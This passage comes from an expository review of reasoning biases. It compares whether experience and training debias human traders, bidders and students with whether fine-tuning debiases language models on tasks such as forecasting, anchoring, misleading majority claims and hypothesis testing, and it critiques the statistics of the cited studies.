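| Akinfaderin and Diallo, program only | 74.7% | 26.3 | 17.4 |

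Akinfaderin and Diallo used the 960 training items, so their results aren't strictly comparable with the others.

*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* argues that the score is far too sensitive for a test of 191 items. Each group has only about 48 arguments, so a single mistake creates a content effect of about 1 and lowers a perfect score from 100 to 58. Gemini's accuracy corresponds to three mistakes, which lowered its score to 45.7. An unbiased system with 98% accuracy would show an average content effect of about 2.3 by chance. Even with 1,000 items, one mistake would lower the score by more than 15 points. The paper compared the entries on the English task with simulated unbiased systems and found that only four entries had a content effect too large to attribute to chance.

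The measure also counts a general tendency to answer "invalid" as a content effect, because half of its formula compares valid with invalid arguments. A larger test wouldn't fix this. Akinfaderin and Diallo's program had a content effect of 26.3, but its accuracy differed by less than 4 points between plausible and implausible arguments of the same validity. Nearly all of the measured effect came from rejecting valid arguments, both plausible and implausible.

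### Choosing when to rewrite

Most problems have no list of valid forms to consult, so the model must still solve them after the rewrite. In *Same Task, Different Statement* (November 2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues studied rewrites of such problems with eight models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They rewrote 1,064 mathematics, logic and programming problems in three ways: listing subgoals, recasting the problem as a different type of task, and removing surface detail. The rewrites were supposed to leave the correct answer unchanged.

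Average accuracy rose from 56.0% on the original problems to 83.6% when a problem counted as solved if the model answered any version correctly. Nobody could achieve that in practice without knowing the answers. Extra attempts don't explain all of the gain. GPT-4o-mini solved 43.7% of the original problems in one attempt, 54.8% in at least one of six attempts, 60.3% when it could also use five ordinary paraphrases, and 76.0% with a fixed set of the structured rewrites. However, a good list of subgoals may already contain part of the solution, as natural frequencies do.

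The best type of rewrite depended on the problem. On classification problems, listing subgoals raised accuracy by 17 points, while recasting the problems as another type of task lowered it by 24. Removing detail produced the largest gain, 34 points on problems that ask for an explanation. That method had an advantage, though, because Zhang and colleagues tried three versions of it and counted the best one, but tried only one version of listing subgoals.

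Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o decide in advance whether and how to rewrite each of 1,064 new problems. Without guidance, it rewrote about a fifth of them, and the solvers' accuracy on those problems fell by 5.6 points. With guidance based on the first set, it rewrote a similar share, and accuracy on those problems rose by 11.0 points. Across all the problems, the gain was only about 2 points. Weaker models benefited most, with accuracy on the rewritten problems rising by 31 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 2 points for GPT-5-mini.

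### When it is unclear what to keep

One rewrite in that study took a question about what a typical person would say caused an event at work and turned it into an evaluation of policy. GPT-4o-mini answered the original correctly but got the new version wrong. To rewrite such a question safely, someone must already know which details people use when they judge causes.

Removing the irrelevant part of a problem, $z$, requires knowing what belongs in the relevant part, $x$. Logic determines what is relevant in most syllogisms, but many decisions have no such rule. For example, a rewrite that reduced the basketball coach's decision to three gambles with equal averages would leave out the score of the game.

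Even a syllogism can be ambiguous. "It is not true that any flower is a plant" could mean that no flowers are plants or that not all of them are. If all roses are flowers, the conclusion that some roses are not plants follows from the first reading but not the second. The competition used the first reading, and the system with the prover used the second. The prover can't resolve the ambiguity, because the choice of translation determines its answer.

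A correct verdict doesn't guarantee that the translation was faithful. Muhamad and colleagues illustrate their method with the argument that some housecats enjoy chasing mice, and any animal that enjoys chasing mice is a feline, so all cats are animals. In their rewritten version, all felines are animals and all cats are animals, so all cats are felines. This turns the original conclusion into a premise and draws a different conclusion. Both arguments are invalid, so the program would still get the right answer.

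The model that rewrites a problem can also carry the bias into the new version. This happened when Basu and Chakraborty had models extract facts for a fixed scoring rule.

Natural frequencies have a similar limit, because someone has to choose which group to count. In the earlier medical test example, 1% of the group had the disease, and a patient with a positive result had an 8% chance of being ill. If the relevant group is instead people with similar symptoms, and 30% of them have the disease, the chance is 79%. Counting makes either calculation easier, but choosing the right group depends on details of the patient's story that a rewrite might remove.

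## Whether experience and training make people rational in new settings

A prompt that asks for careful reasoning, or a program that rewrites a problem, must be applied again to each new problem. People who have learned to avoid a mistake might not need that help. Economists have looked for such people in markets, where mistakes cost money, and psychologists have tried to train people to avoid mistakes.

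### Reluctance to trade

Suppose an experimenter gives half of a group a mug and the other half a chocolate bar, then offers everyone a swap. If a share $p$ of people prefer the mug, then $p$ of those holding chocolate should swap, and so should $1-p$ of those holding mugs. Whatever people like, the average of the two rates is

$$\frac{p+(1-p)}{2}=\frac12$$

In practice, far fewer than half usually swap, so people's choice between the same two objects depends on which one they already hold. Economists call this the endowment effect. According to prospect theory, giving up the mug feels like a loss relative to the reference point, and a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size.

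John List (2003), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, tested whether trading experience makes people more rational at a show for sports card collectors. Visitors and professional dealers filled out a survey and received one of two baseball souvenirs of similar value, which they could then swap for the other. About 45% of the 74 dealers swapped. Among the 74 visitors, 14 of the 30 who normally made at least six trades a month swapped (47%), compared with 3 of the other 44 (7%). Standard theory predicts that about half of each group would swap, and the experienced traders came close to that.

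The comparison can't show that trading taught them anything, because people who don't mind parting with their belongings may trade more. List also ran four trading sessions a week apart with the same people, and their endowment effect shrank without disappearing. That suggests learning, although people may also have become used to the exercise. In 2011 List published a stronger test, which randomly assigned some people to gain more market experience. This reduced the endowment effect, so differences in who chooses to trade can't be the whole explanation.

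The effect of trading experience also seemed to carry over to other goods. In a 2004 experiment, List offered people at a card market ordinary mugs and chocolate bars. Those who made eleven or more card trades a month showed a smaller endowment effect than those who made fewer.

### What traders learn

List suggested that experienced traders are more certain of what they want or what goods are worth. Engelmann and Hollard (2009), in *A Shock Therapy Against the “Endowment Effect”*, point out that this doesn't explain the results with mugs very well, because years of dealing in sports cards shouldn't make anyone surer whether they prefer a mug to chocolate.

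They propose that people are often unsure about trading itself. A person may fear being cheated, expect some hidden cost, or worry about offending an experimenter by returning what looks like a gift. When two goods are worth about the same, even a small worry is enough to prevent a swap. Traders who get over these worries can then swap any kind of good. On this account, people learn this slowly in a market because they avoid the trades that would show them their worries were exaggerated.

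Engelmann and Hollard tested the idea with 74 participants, mostly economics students, in Martinique:

1. In each of three rounds, every participant received one of two goods, such as a packet of coffee or a packet of rice, and had five minutes to trade with the others.
2. In two sessions, trading was voluntary. In the other two, anyone who still had the kind of good they started with at the end of a round had to give it back.
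3. Afterward, each participant received either a rewritable DVD or a pack of paper for filling out a survey. In a separate room, the experimenter offered to swap it for the other item.

On average, 32% of people swapped in the last step after voluntary trading, and 46% did after forced trading. Practice alone did not seem to help. In the voluntary sessions, 3 of the 10 people who had traded at least twice accepted the final swap, the same number as among the 10 who had never traded.

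This tentatively supports their theory, but the experiment was small, and the difference between forced and voluntary trading fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). Forced trading may also have made participants think the experimenter wanted them to trade. Engelmann and Hollard reply that such a concern is about trading, not the value of the goods. That is a fair defense of their distinction, but it doesn't show whether forced practice would make people trade more when nobody is watching.

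Their theory also changes what it means to be free of the endowment effect. Someone who keeps a mug because swapping seems risky may have consistent preferences but a mistaken belief about trading. Experience would then correct the belief, and the correction would carry over to any exchange that looks similar. List's 2011 experiment doesn't settle whether this happens, because randomly assigning experience shows that people learned something but not what they learned.

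Either way, the move from cards to mugs is a modest transfer, because the task was still to swap one object for another in a familiar place. Al-Ubaydli and List (2016), in *Field Experiments in Markets*, conclude from a wider review that many anomalies disappear when traders are experienced. But some persist even in a trader's own market. List reported in 2002 that people, including professional dealers, offered more for ten good sports cards than for the same ten plus three in poor condition when they saw only one of the sets.

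### Traders who watch their losses

Haigh and List (2002), in *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, found that professional traders handled gains and losses worse than students did, though one might expect the traders to do better. The study, published in final form in 2005, included 54 people who worked on the trading floor of the Chicago Board of Trade.

Loss aversion, the extra weight people give to losses, is myopic when a person judges each result separately rather than the total. In the experiment, participants received 100 units in each of nine rounds and chose how much to bet. Each unit bet had a one-in-three chance of gaining 2.5 units and was otherwise lost. The average gain was about 0.17 units per unit bet, so someone who cared only about expected earnings would bet everything.

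If a person gives losses $\delta$ times as much weight as gains, the value of a single bet is

$$\tfrac13(2.5)-\tfrac23\delta$$

which is positive only if $\delta$ is below 1.25. Three bets taken together can produce three wins, two, one or none, and their combined value is

$$\tfrac{1}{27}(7.5)+\tfrac{6}{27}(4)+\tfrac{12}{27}(0.5)-\tfrac{8}{27}(3\delta)$$

This is positive if $\delta$ is below about 1.56. A single bet loses two thirds of the time, but three bets together lose overall only 30% of the time, because one win more than makes up for two losses. Someone with a $\delta$ of 1.4 would therefore reject each bet on its own but accept all three together.

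Half of the design used this difference. One group chose a bet and learned the result in every round. The other chose one bet for three rounds at a time and learned only the combined result. These are the average bets:

| Participants | Result after every round | Result after every three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 54 traders | 45 | 75 |
| 64 students | 51 | 62.5 |

Seeing results less often raised the traders' bets by 30 units and the students' bets by fewer than 12. When traders later bet their winnings from the first nine rounds, they risked about 60% of the money if they saw results infrequently and less than 40% if they saw them frequently.

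The two versions aren't strictly equivalent, since people who bet every round can change their bets between rounds. But this can't explain why they bet less, because they could have made the same bet three times. The difference between traders and students came mainly from traders betting more when results were infrequent. When results were frequent, traders did not bet reliably less than students. The trader group also included clerks and other exchange staff, though Haigh and List found no statistical difference between them and the rest.

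Professional traders also showed the bias in their normal work, which makes it less likely that the earlier result came from the unfamiliar setting of a casino-like game in a meeting room. *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?* (Francis Larson, John List and Robert Metcalfe, 2016) varied how often traders saw prices on the job. Those who saw prices infrequently invested 33% more in risky assets and earned 53% more profit. Experience may not correct the bias because a trader who checks prices constantly never sees what would have happened with fewer checks.

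### Contractors who bid too low

Conversely, people who do well at work can make beginners' mistakes in a laboratory. In *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions* (Dyer, Kagel and Levin, 1989), Houston construction executives with an average of more than 20 years in the industry bid for imaginary contracts.

In each auction, the lowest bidder won the contract, received the amount of the bid and paid the cost of the work. The cost was the same for everyone, but nobody knew it in advance. Each bidder received a private estimate of it that could be off by up to $\varepsilon$ dollars in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely.

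An estimate like this is right on average, but the estimate of the person who wins usually isn't. The lowest bid tends to come from the bidder with the lowest estimate, who has probably underestimated the cost. Away from the ends of the possible range of costs, if $N$ bidders take part and $c$ is the lowest estimate, the expected cost is

$$c+\frac{N-1}{N+1}\,\varepsilon$$

With four bidders, errors of up to $12 and a lowest estimate of $100, the expected cost is $107.20. A bid of $105 seems to earn $5 but loses $2.20 on average. Economists call this kind of loss the winner's curse. In equilibrium, bidders add roughly $\varepsilon$ (here $12) to their estimates, so the winner would bid about $112 and make an average profit of $4.80.

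The executives lost an average of $1.01 per auction, and economics students with almost no experience in such experiments lost $0.37. Neither average is clearly different from zero, but bidders in equilibrium would have earned more than $5. The winning bid was below the expected cost in 16 of the executives' 24 auctions and in 63 of the students' 96.

Increasing the number of bidders to seven should have made the executives more cautious, because the lowest of seven estimates is likely to be further below the true cost. They raised their bids slightly, but not enough, and their losses grew. Announcing the highest estimate should have lowered the winning bid by about $1.60. Instead the bid rose by $2.91, as if the announcement had alerted bidders to their mistake. With only five executives, the study is better evidence of whether experts can fall for the winner's curse than of how often they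 do.

Dyer and colleagues argue that successful contractors did badly in the experiment because they had learned rules of thumb that depend on details of their industry. After hearing the instructions, one executive asked, "What is my overhead at this time?" The question makes sense for a construction company, whose costs depend on what other work it has, but it had no answer in the experiment. Dyer and colleagues reject lack of effort as an explanation, since the contractors' bids responded sensibly to their estimates.

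Some of the contractors' success may come from the rules of their industry rather than skill in bidding. Dyer and Kagel's follow-up, *Bidding in Common Value Auctions* (1996), describes how the industry lets contractors escape the consequences of bidding too low. A firm that can get out of a bad contract has less need to understand the winner's curse, but in a laboratory only its own judgment could help it.

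### Footballers and unpredictable play

A football player taking penalty kicks does best by mixing sides unpredictably, in proportions that give the goalkeeper no reason to favor either side. Game theorists call this a minimax strategy. Studies of professional matches have found that kicks to different sides succeed about equally often and that one kick doesn't predict the next, as the theory requires. Students in laboratory games usually follow the strategy much less closely.

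Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij (2008) asked in *Experientia Docet* whether footballers can do the same with cards. In one of their games, two players each show one of four cards, called here the diamond, heart, club and spade. Player 1 wins if exactly one player shows the diamond, or if both show the same card from the other three. Player 2 wins if both show the diamond, or if they show different cards from the other three.

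Suppose player 1 shows the diamond with probability $d$ and the other suits equally often. Player 2 then wins with probability $d$ by showing the diamond, and with probability $\tfrac23(1-d)$ by showing any other card. Player 1 leaves no opening if these are equal:

$$d=\tfrac23(1-d)\quad\Rightarrow\quad d=\tfrac25$$

The same calculation for player 2 gives the same mix, 40% diamonds and 20% each of the other three suits. The Spanish professionals in the experiment came very close, playing diamonds 39.8% of the time overall and the other suits 20.0%, 19.8% and 20.4%. Palacios-Huerta and Volij concluded that the players had carried a skill from the field into the laboratory.

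Levitt, List and Reiley (2009), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, repeated the card game with 32 people from three American football clubs, nearly all professional players. They also tested students, bridge players and professional poker players recruited at the World Series of Poker. Each group's average was within a few percentage points of the right mix, but many individuals were further off. Among the footballers, 63% in one role and 25% in the other were more than 10 points off for at least one card. In the Spanish study, the figure was 5%.

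In a second game, poker players were worse than students at mixing their choices, even though they should be good at it, since predictable players lose money. The right mix was 67% red cards and 33% black. The poker players played red only 56% of the time, and the students 61%.

The poker players might have had a good reason to deviate from minimax play, because it is not the best strategy against an opponent with a weakness. To check this, Levitt and colleagues had some of them play a computer and warned them that it played correctly and would exploit their mistakes. The players still departed from the minimax mix. They also failed to take full advantage of a computer that chose all cards equally often. Against that computer, they won 57.5% of the money in the four-card game, when the best response would have won 62.5%.

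Levitt and colleagues suspect that the players didn't connect the game with what they knew. They asked 12 of the footballers whether it reminded them of any other game, and none mentioned penalties. They asked the other 20 directly about penalties, and only five said the game was clearly comparable to them.

The two experiments differed in several ways, any of which might matter. The Americans played 75 rounds in each of two roles, while the Spanish players had 200 rounds in one. The Americans also played against teammates in their locker rooms, without screens to hide their cards, and there weren't enough goalkeepers to put one in every pair.

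Some of the Americans may also have had no skill to transfer, since few footballers ever take penalties in a match and 44% of those asked about their strategy said they always did the same thing. The poker players are a better test in that respect because they played an average of 25 hours a week, and most had made money from poker in the previous year.

Wooders (2010), in *Does Experience Teach?*, challenged the original result using its own data. Spanish professionals who showed a card too often in the first half of the experiment tended to show it too seldom in the second. Their totals came out right partly because they corrected earlier imbalances, whereas a random player's choices don't depend on earlier ones. By this and other measures, Wooders found that the students in the study played closer to minimax than the professionals did. The professionals may well have brought a useful habit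 from football, such as not favoring one option for long, but the evidence that they brought the minimax strategy itself is weak.

### Teaching a general rule

People who learn a method on the job usually get no explanation of why it works. A teacher can explain why, which might make the method easier to use in other settings.

Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett (1986) taught the law of large numbers in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*. The larger a sample is, the closer its average is likely to be to the true average. A baseball player who gets a hit in 30% of attempts has about an 11% chance of getting at least 9 hits in the next 20 attempts, a rate of 45%, but practically no chance of keeping up that rate over 500 attempts. Some players will therefore have spectacular records in the first weeks of a season, but nobody will maintain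 one for the whole year.

Fong and colleagues gave some people a short lesson on the rule and showed others worked examples of how to apply it. Both kinds of training led people to use statistical reasoning more often and better on everyday problems. When the examples all came from one type of problem, people improved just as much on the other types. Training transferred much better here than in the card games or auctions.

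But these people got the problems right after the lesson, which could have cued them to use it. In another experiment in the same paper, researchers removed that cue by telephoning students from a statistics course at home, supposedly for a survey about sports, and asking them to explain facts like the one about early batting records. Students called at the end of the course gave more statistical explanations than those called at the beginning. This is stronger evidence of far transfer than the effect of the short lesson, because the questions were disguised as a survey unrelated to the course.

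Logic is harder to teach this way. In *Pragmatic versus Syntactic Approaches to Training Deductive Reasoning* (1986), Patricia Cheng, Keith Holyoak and colleagues tried to improve performance on Wason's card task. People improved when they received both an abstract lesson on what "if p, then q" means and examples of card problems, but neither helped by itself. A full university course in logic made almost no difference. A brief lesson on obligations had a substantial effect, and it built on the kind of schema that makes rules about permission easier.

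The lessons in logic and statistics both taught an abstract rule, but Nisbett and his colleagues thought that people already have a rough version of the law of large numbers from experience with things like weather and sports. A statistics lesson therefore improves a rule they already use. Most people have no everyday version of the logician's "if", so a lesson on it gives them a rule but little idea of when to apply it, which would explain why adding examples helped.

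### Training against bias

Newer programs teach people about the biases themselves. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Carey Morewedge and colleagues had people play a computer game or watch a video about biases such as anchoring and confirmation bias. The game reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The video reduced it by at least 19% at both times. Only the game gave people practice and feedback on their own mistakes, which probably helped.

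Asking people about biases after a course on biases still tests only near transfer. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) ran a harder test in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. They gave 290 graduate students in three professional programs a single training session against confirmation bias. The students also solved a business case in an ordinary class, and nobody told them it was related to the training. Their timetables determined whether they had the training before or after the case.

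The case was modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. The data seemed to support going ahead, and students had to look for evidence against launching to see the danger. Students who had already taken the training were 29% less likely to choose the inferior option that fitted the initial hypothesis. Their written answers suggested that they had tested that hypothesis in a less one-sided way.

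This is one of the best demonstrations that debiasing training transfers, but it used only one case, in which the cautious choice was right. Training that merely made students more hesitant would also have improved their results. A second case in which caution was the mistake could have ruled out that explanation. The students were also working on a classroom case rather than a real launch decision, although the paper's title includes the word "field".

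A later review by Johan Korteling and colleagues (2021), *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, found only 12 studies that adequately tested whether the effects of training last at least two weeks or carry over to different tasks. All 12 tested retention, but only one tested transfer. The training games often still worked after the delay, but the reviewers judged the evidence insufficient to conclude that such training substantially improves real decisions.

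### Noticing that a rule applies

People often fail to use a method they have learned because nothing reminds them of it. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak showed this in the early 1980s with a medical puzzle. A doctor has to destroy a tumor with rays, but rays strong enough to kill it will also damage the healthy tissue they pass through. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions.

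Only about 10% of people solve the medical puzzle on their own. Gick and Holyoak had others first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads, because a large force on any one road would set off mines. About 30% of them then solved the puzzle, and around 75% did when the experimenters suggested using the story. Many readers therefore remembered the method and could apply it, but didn't see that it was relevant.

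People were more likely to use a solution without a hint after comparing two stories that shared it, and also when the general principle was stated alongside the stories. Someone who reads only a story about a fortress may remember it as a story about war. A second story on a different subject, such as a fire that many small hoses put out together, shows which details don't matter. In the terms used for decision problems, varied examples keep the relevant part $x$ the same while changing the presentation $z$.

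People also need feedback that lets them identify their mistake. Engelmann and Hollard's voluntary traders got feedback on every trade they made, but none on the trades they avoided. The contractors would learn of their losses after winning a job, but a loss can have many causes, including bad weather and labor trouble, so they couldn't tell from a loss alone that the lowest of several estimates is probably too low.

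The setting in which people learn a rule also matters more as time passes. In a 1991 study, Fong and Nisbett taught people the law of large numbers with examples from either sports or ability tests. Immediately afterward, people did equally well on both subjects. Two weeks later, they had lost some of the benefit on the subject they hadn't practiced, but not on the one they had. They still did better on the unpracticed subject than people without training, so they had retained part of the general rule.

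## Whether debiasing a model carries over to new content

Researchers have more control over a model's retraining than over what a trader learns from ten years on an exchange floor, because they can choose every example the model sees. In the 2024 journal version of *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen and colleagues suspected that fully consistent reasoning would require changes to training, and asked whether models might benefit from something like a formal education. Several teams have since trained models against particular biases, but those models had at most 32 billion parameters and are far behind the strongest models of late 2026.

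How much these experiments reveal about transfer depends on how far the test is from the training. Suppose a model learns to ignore false claims about what most people answered, using questions from law exams. A test could then change any of the following:

| What is new in the test | Example |
|---|---|
| Only the items | Other law questions with a false claim about the majority |
| The subject | Biology questions with a false claim about the majority |
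| The bias | Law questions with a false claim about an expert's opinion |
| The kind of task | Negotiating a price with someone who quotes a misleading figure |

Changing only the subject is the most direct test of whether debiasing carries over to new content.

### New items

In April 2026, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, tried to stop Qwen3-32B from overreacting to recent numbers. The model saw 40 values from a random series and forecast the next two. As in Bini and colleagues' forecasting task, each value keeps a fraction $\rho$ of the previous one, so the best forecast of the next value is $\rho$ times the latest one. To measure overreaction, the team compared each change of forecast with the error that followed:

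$$\text{error}=a+b\times\text{revision}$$

Here the error is the actual value minus the final forecast. If the model raises a forecast from 10 to 20 and the value turns out to be 15, the revision is +10 and the error is −5. A negative $b$ therefore means the model tends to revise too far.

Gao and colleagues first tried two instructions, then fine-tuned the model on about 30,000 examples with the correct forecasts. These are the values of $b$ on new series:

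| Version of the model | $\rho=0$ | $\rho=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | −0.456 | −0.260 |
| Told it is a rational investor | −0.472 | −0.255 |
| Warned about extrapolating recent trends | −0.438 | −0.150 |
| Fine-tuned | −0.073 | −0.027 |

After fine-tuning, $b$ was statistically indistinguishable from zero at all six values of $\rho$ tested. This slightly overstates the improvement, because erratic forecasts two steps ahead also pull $b$ toward zero. When $\rho$ is 0, past values don't help predict future ones, so the best forecast is always 0. The model's forecasts for the next value improved in this case, with their standard deviation falling from 18.9 to 4.0. For forecasts two steps ahead, the standard deviation fell only from 21.2 to 12.1, and the average moved from 3.0 to 6.0, further from 0.

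The team fine-tuned a separate copy of the model to predict a stock's monthly return from its returns over the previous 12 months. Before training, an extra percentage point of return in the latest month raised the forecast by 0.394 points. After training on data from 2001 to 2011, the same increase lowered the forecast by 0.120 points in a test covering 2016 to 2024. In that period, an extra point of return actually lowered the next month's return by only about 0.048 points on average, so the training overcorrected. The average forecast also rose from 1.1% to 2.9% a month, although actual returns averaged 1.1%.

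Gao and colleagues do not report testing either copy on the other's task, so their results show transfer only to new items. The first copy had to judge from the numbers how persistent each series was, a skill that could help elsewhere. The second learned that stock returns tend to reverse, which would be wrong for a series whose values persist.

### New sets of questions

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested whether resistance to anchoring carries over to a different set of questions. Their method changes how a model learns from people's preferences. Developers usually assume that the probability of someone preferring answer A to answer B is

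$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the qualities of the two answers and $\beta$ is how reliably people choose the better one. Developers normally use the same $\beta$ for every comparison. Horter and colleagues lowered it when another language model judged that the preferred answer was biased, so that the comparison counted for less.

After training on one small dataset in which three quarters of the preferences favored biased answers, Mistral 7B gave the unbiased answer 44.3% of the time on 100 anchoring questions from another dataset, compared with 37.7% for the original model. The improvement was statistically significant, but each question had only two options, so random guessing would have averaged 50%. The original was a base model, so some of the improvement may come from learning to answer in the expected form.

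### New subjects and new biases

In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test of transfer to new subjects and biases. They argue that models follow misleading cues because agreeing with a consensus or an authority was often rewarded in earlier training. Their method, Epistemic Independence Training, uses reinforcement learning on questions with an added claim, such as that 90% of people choose a certain answer. The claim is right half the time, so it gives no information about the correct answer.

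The model gets a small reward for writing out its reasoning in the required format. With two options to choose from, the rest of the reward is:

| | The claim is right | The claim is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers correctly | $1$ | $1+\gamma_1$ |
| The model answers incorrectly | $-\gamma_2$ | $-\gamma_1$ |

The constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are positive. Agreeing with a correct claim earns no bonus, because a bonus might teach the model to follow every claim.

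Wang and colleagues say the best policy is to ignore the claim entirely, which is true for a model that knows the answer but not always for one that is unsure. A correct answer is worth $1+\gamma_2$ more than an incorrect one when the claim is right, and $1+2\gamma_1$ more when it is wrong. Unless $\gamma_2 = 2\gamma_1$, an unsure model can earn more by leaning toward the claim or against it.

It still matters a great deal that half the claims in training are correct. In a comparison where every training claim was wrong, the model learned to oppose claims. The share of its answers that stayed the same rose from 63.6% to 84.2% when the claim was false, but fell from 90.4% to 71.2% when the claim was correct.

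The training questions covered mathematics, physics, law and chemistry, and the test questions covered biology, computer science, economics and health. Training used only claims about the majority. The tests added claims about expert opinion, irrelevant information that pointed to one answer, and changes in the order of the options. These are the percentages of test questions that Qwen3-4B answered correctly:

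| Test condition | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Independence training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 77.0 | 82.0 | 84.4 |
| False majority claim | 70.1 | 80.5 | 83.3 |
| False expert claim | 73.1 | 74.2 | 75.6 |
| Distraction toward the wrong answer | 45.9 | 80.5 | 85.0 |
| Distraction toward the right answer | 78.8 | 79.7 | 77.5 |
| Right answer listed second | 47.7 | 75.0 | 40.9 |

Ordinary fine-tuning, which taught the model to imitate good answers to the same training questions, did better in the last two rows. When the right option came second, 65.6% of answers stayed the same after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 36.4% after independence training.

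Resistance to false majority claims did carry over to new subjects. Accuracy rose by 13.2 points with such a claim and by 7.4 points without any cue, so general improvement doesn't explain the whole gain. Wang and colleagues also reported how often answers stayed the same after a cue was added. With two options, every changed answer goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so we can use their figures to estimate how often the cue turned a right answer wrong. For false majority claims, this fell from about 22% of all questions to 11%.

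The evidence for transfer to new biases is much weaker. False expert claims spoiled about 18% of answers both before and after training. The small rise in accuracy seems to come from the model's general improvement rather than from greater resistance to these claims.

Ordinary fine-tuning produced 35 points of the 39-point gain on misleading distractions, which weakens what looks like the best evidence of transfer. The original model's score is also suspicious. Wang and colleagues report accuracies of 78.8% and 45.9% on the two kinds of distraction both for these questions and for a separate set of validation questions, even though the validation questions covered different subjects and the model did much worse on them without a cue. One pair of numbers may be a copying error. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B gained only 6 points on misleading distractions.

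The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is also uncertain. The test percentages for ordinary fine-tuning all match whole numbers out of 128, which suggests it was tested on fewer than the full 432 questions. If so, a difference of 4 or 5 points could easily be due to chance.

An expert's opinion can be real evidence, so ignoring it isn't always wise. Wang and colleagues report that the trained model did not reject legitimate authority in a separate test, but they call for broader tests.

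Debiasing can also transfer between social biases. According to *Debias It Yourself* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B learned debiasing procedures using examples of gender bias, and also showed less bias on social dimensions the training had not covered. Every procedure in the study helped. But these biases all involve judging people by their group, so they have more in common than anchoring and framing do.

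Instructions can help with one type of bias and hurt with another. The experiments in *CogBias* used GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, all from 2024. Debiasing prompts lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on judgment problems involving biases such as anchoring and sunk costs, but raised it by 5.9 points on questions about social stereotypes. They worked best against the habit of choosing the first option, where the score for ignoring position rose by 40.5 points. The size of that last gain depends on the scale:

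$$\text{position independence}=1-2\,\lvert p_{\text{first}}-0.5\rvert$$

Here $p_{\text{first}}$ is how often the model chooses the first option. As long as the model chooses that option more than half the time, a gain of 40.5 points means it chooses it about 20 percentage points less often. The gain is still large, but comparing it directly with the 4.4-point loss would exaggerate the difference.

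### New kinds of task

A habit may carry over further than resistance to a particular cue. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) used another of Peter Wason's puzzles to study how models test their own guesses. The player learns that 2, 4, 6 follows a hidden rule, then proposes other triples and hears whether they follow it too. Someone who suspects the rule is "even numbers rising by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and hear yes, which is consistent with the guess. Trying 1, 2, 3 would also get a yes, because the rule is that the numbers increase, and this would show that the guess is too narrow.

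In tests of eleven models and settings, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the models often proposed triples that fit their current guess. Instructions to look for opposites or counterexamples raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Jhaveri and colleagues then trained models to do this without the instructions. The trained models also became less biased and more successful at the Blicket test, in which the player works out which objects activate a machine. They also got better at correcting their own wrong answers in mathematics.

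This is some of the best evidence that a debiasing habit can carry over to a different kind of task. But looking for counterexamples isn't always the best method. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that a test that fits the current guess can refute it when the hidden rule is narrower. For example, if the player guesses "increasing numbers" and the real rule is "even numbers rising by two", the triple 1, 2, 3 fits the guess but not the rule, so testing it reveals the mistake. Most of their hidden rules were broad, so the habit their training rewarded suited the game.

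Better performance on a new task doesn't prove that a model has become less biased. Turning on extended reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41%, but the ratio of tests that contradicted its guess to tests that fit it fell from 0.50 to 0.14, a sign of stronger confirmation bias.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Like an Economist*, tested whether training on written economic problems carries over to playing games. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning on 1,800 problems. Correct answers on 300 new problems rose from 145 to 186. They then had the model play ten games against copies of itself, with 20 trials of each. The share of trials in which the players reached an equilibrium rose from 59% to 69%.

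Two games account for about three quarters of the gain, and the share fell in two others. In a second set of ten games, against GPT-4o-mini, the average win rate rose from 49% to 56%, but with only ten trials per game, that difference could be due to chance. The training problems also included game theory, such as finding equilibria and punishing a partner in repeated games, so the model had already studied the relevant theory, though it still had to move from answering questions to playing.

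Reaching equilibrium more often doesn't always lead to better outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained model reached equilibrium every time, up from 95%, so both players always defected.

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained models to learn a traveler's tastes. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights and then saw which one the traveler chose. The flights differed in price, duration, stops and departure time. Without this training, the models tended to rely on simple rules. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* gives the example of assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

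The team compared two kinds of fine-tuning. In one, the model imitated an all-knowing assistant that always recommended the traveler's favorite. In the other, it imitated a Bayesian assistant, which began with every set of tastes equally likely and updated the probabilities after each choice. These are the percentages of correct recommendations after five rounds:

| Model | Original | All-knowing teacher | Bayesian teacher |
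|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | 68 |

The Bayesian assistant itself reached 81%. It was a better teacher than the all-knowing assistant even though it made mistakes, probably because its recommendations followed from the evidence so far. The all-knowing assistant's first recommendation depends on tastes that the model can't yet infer.

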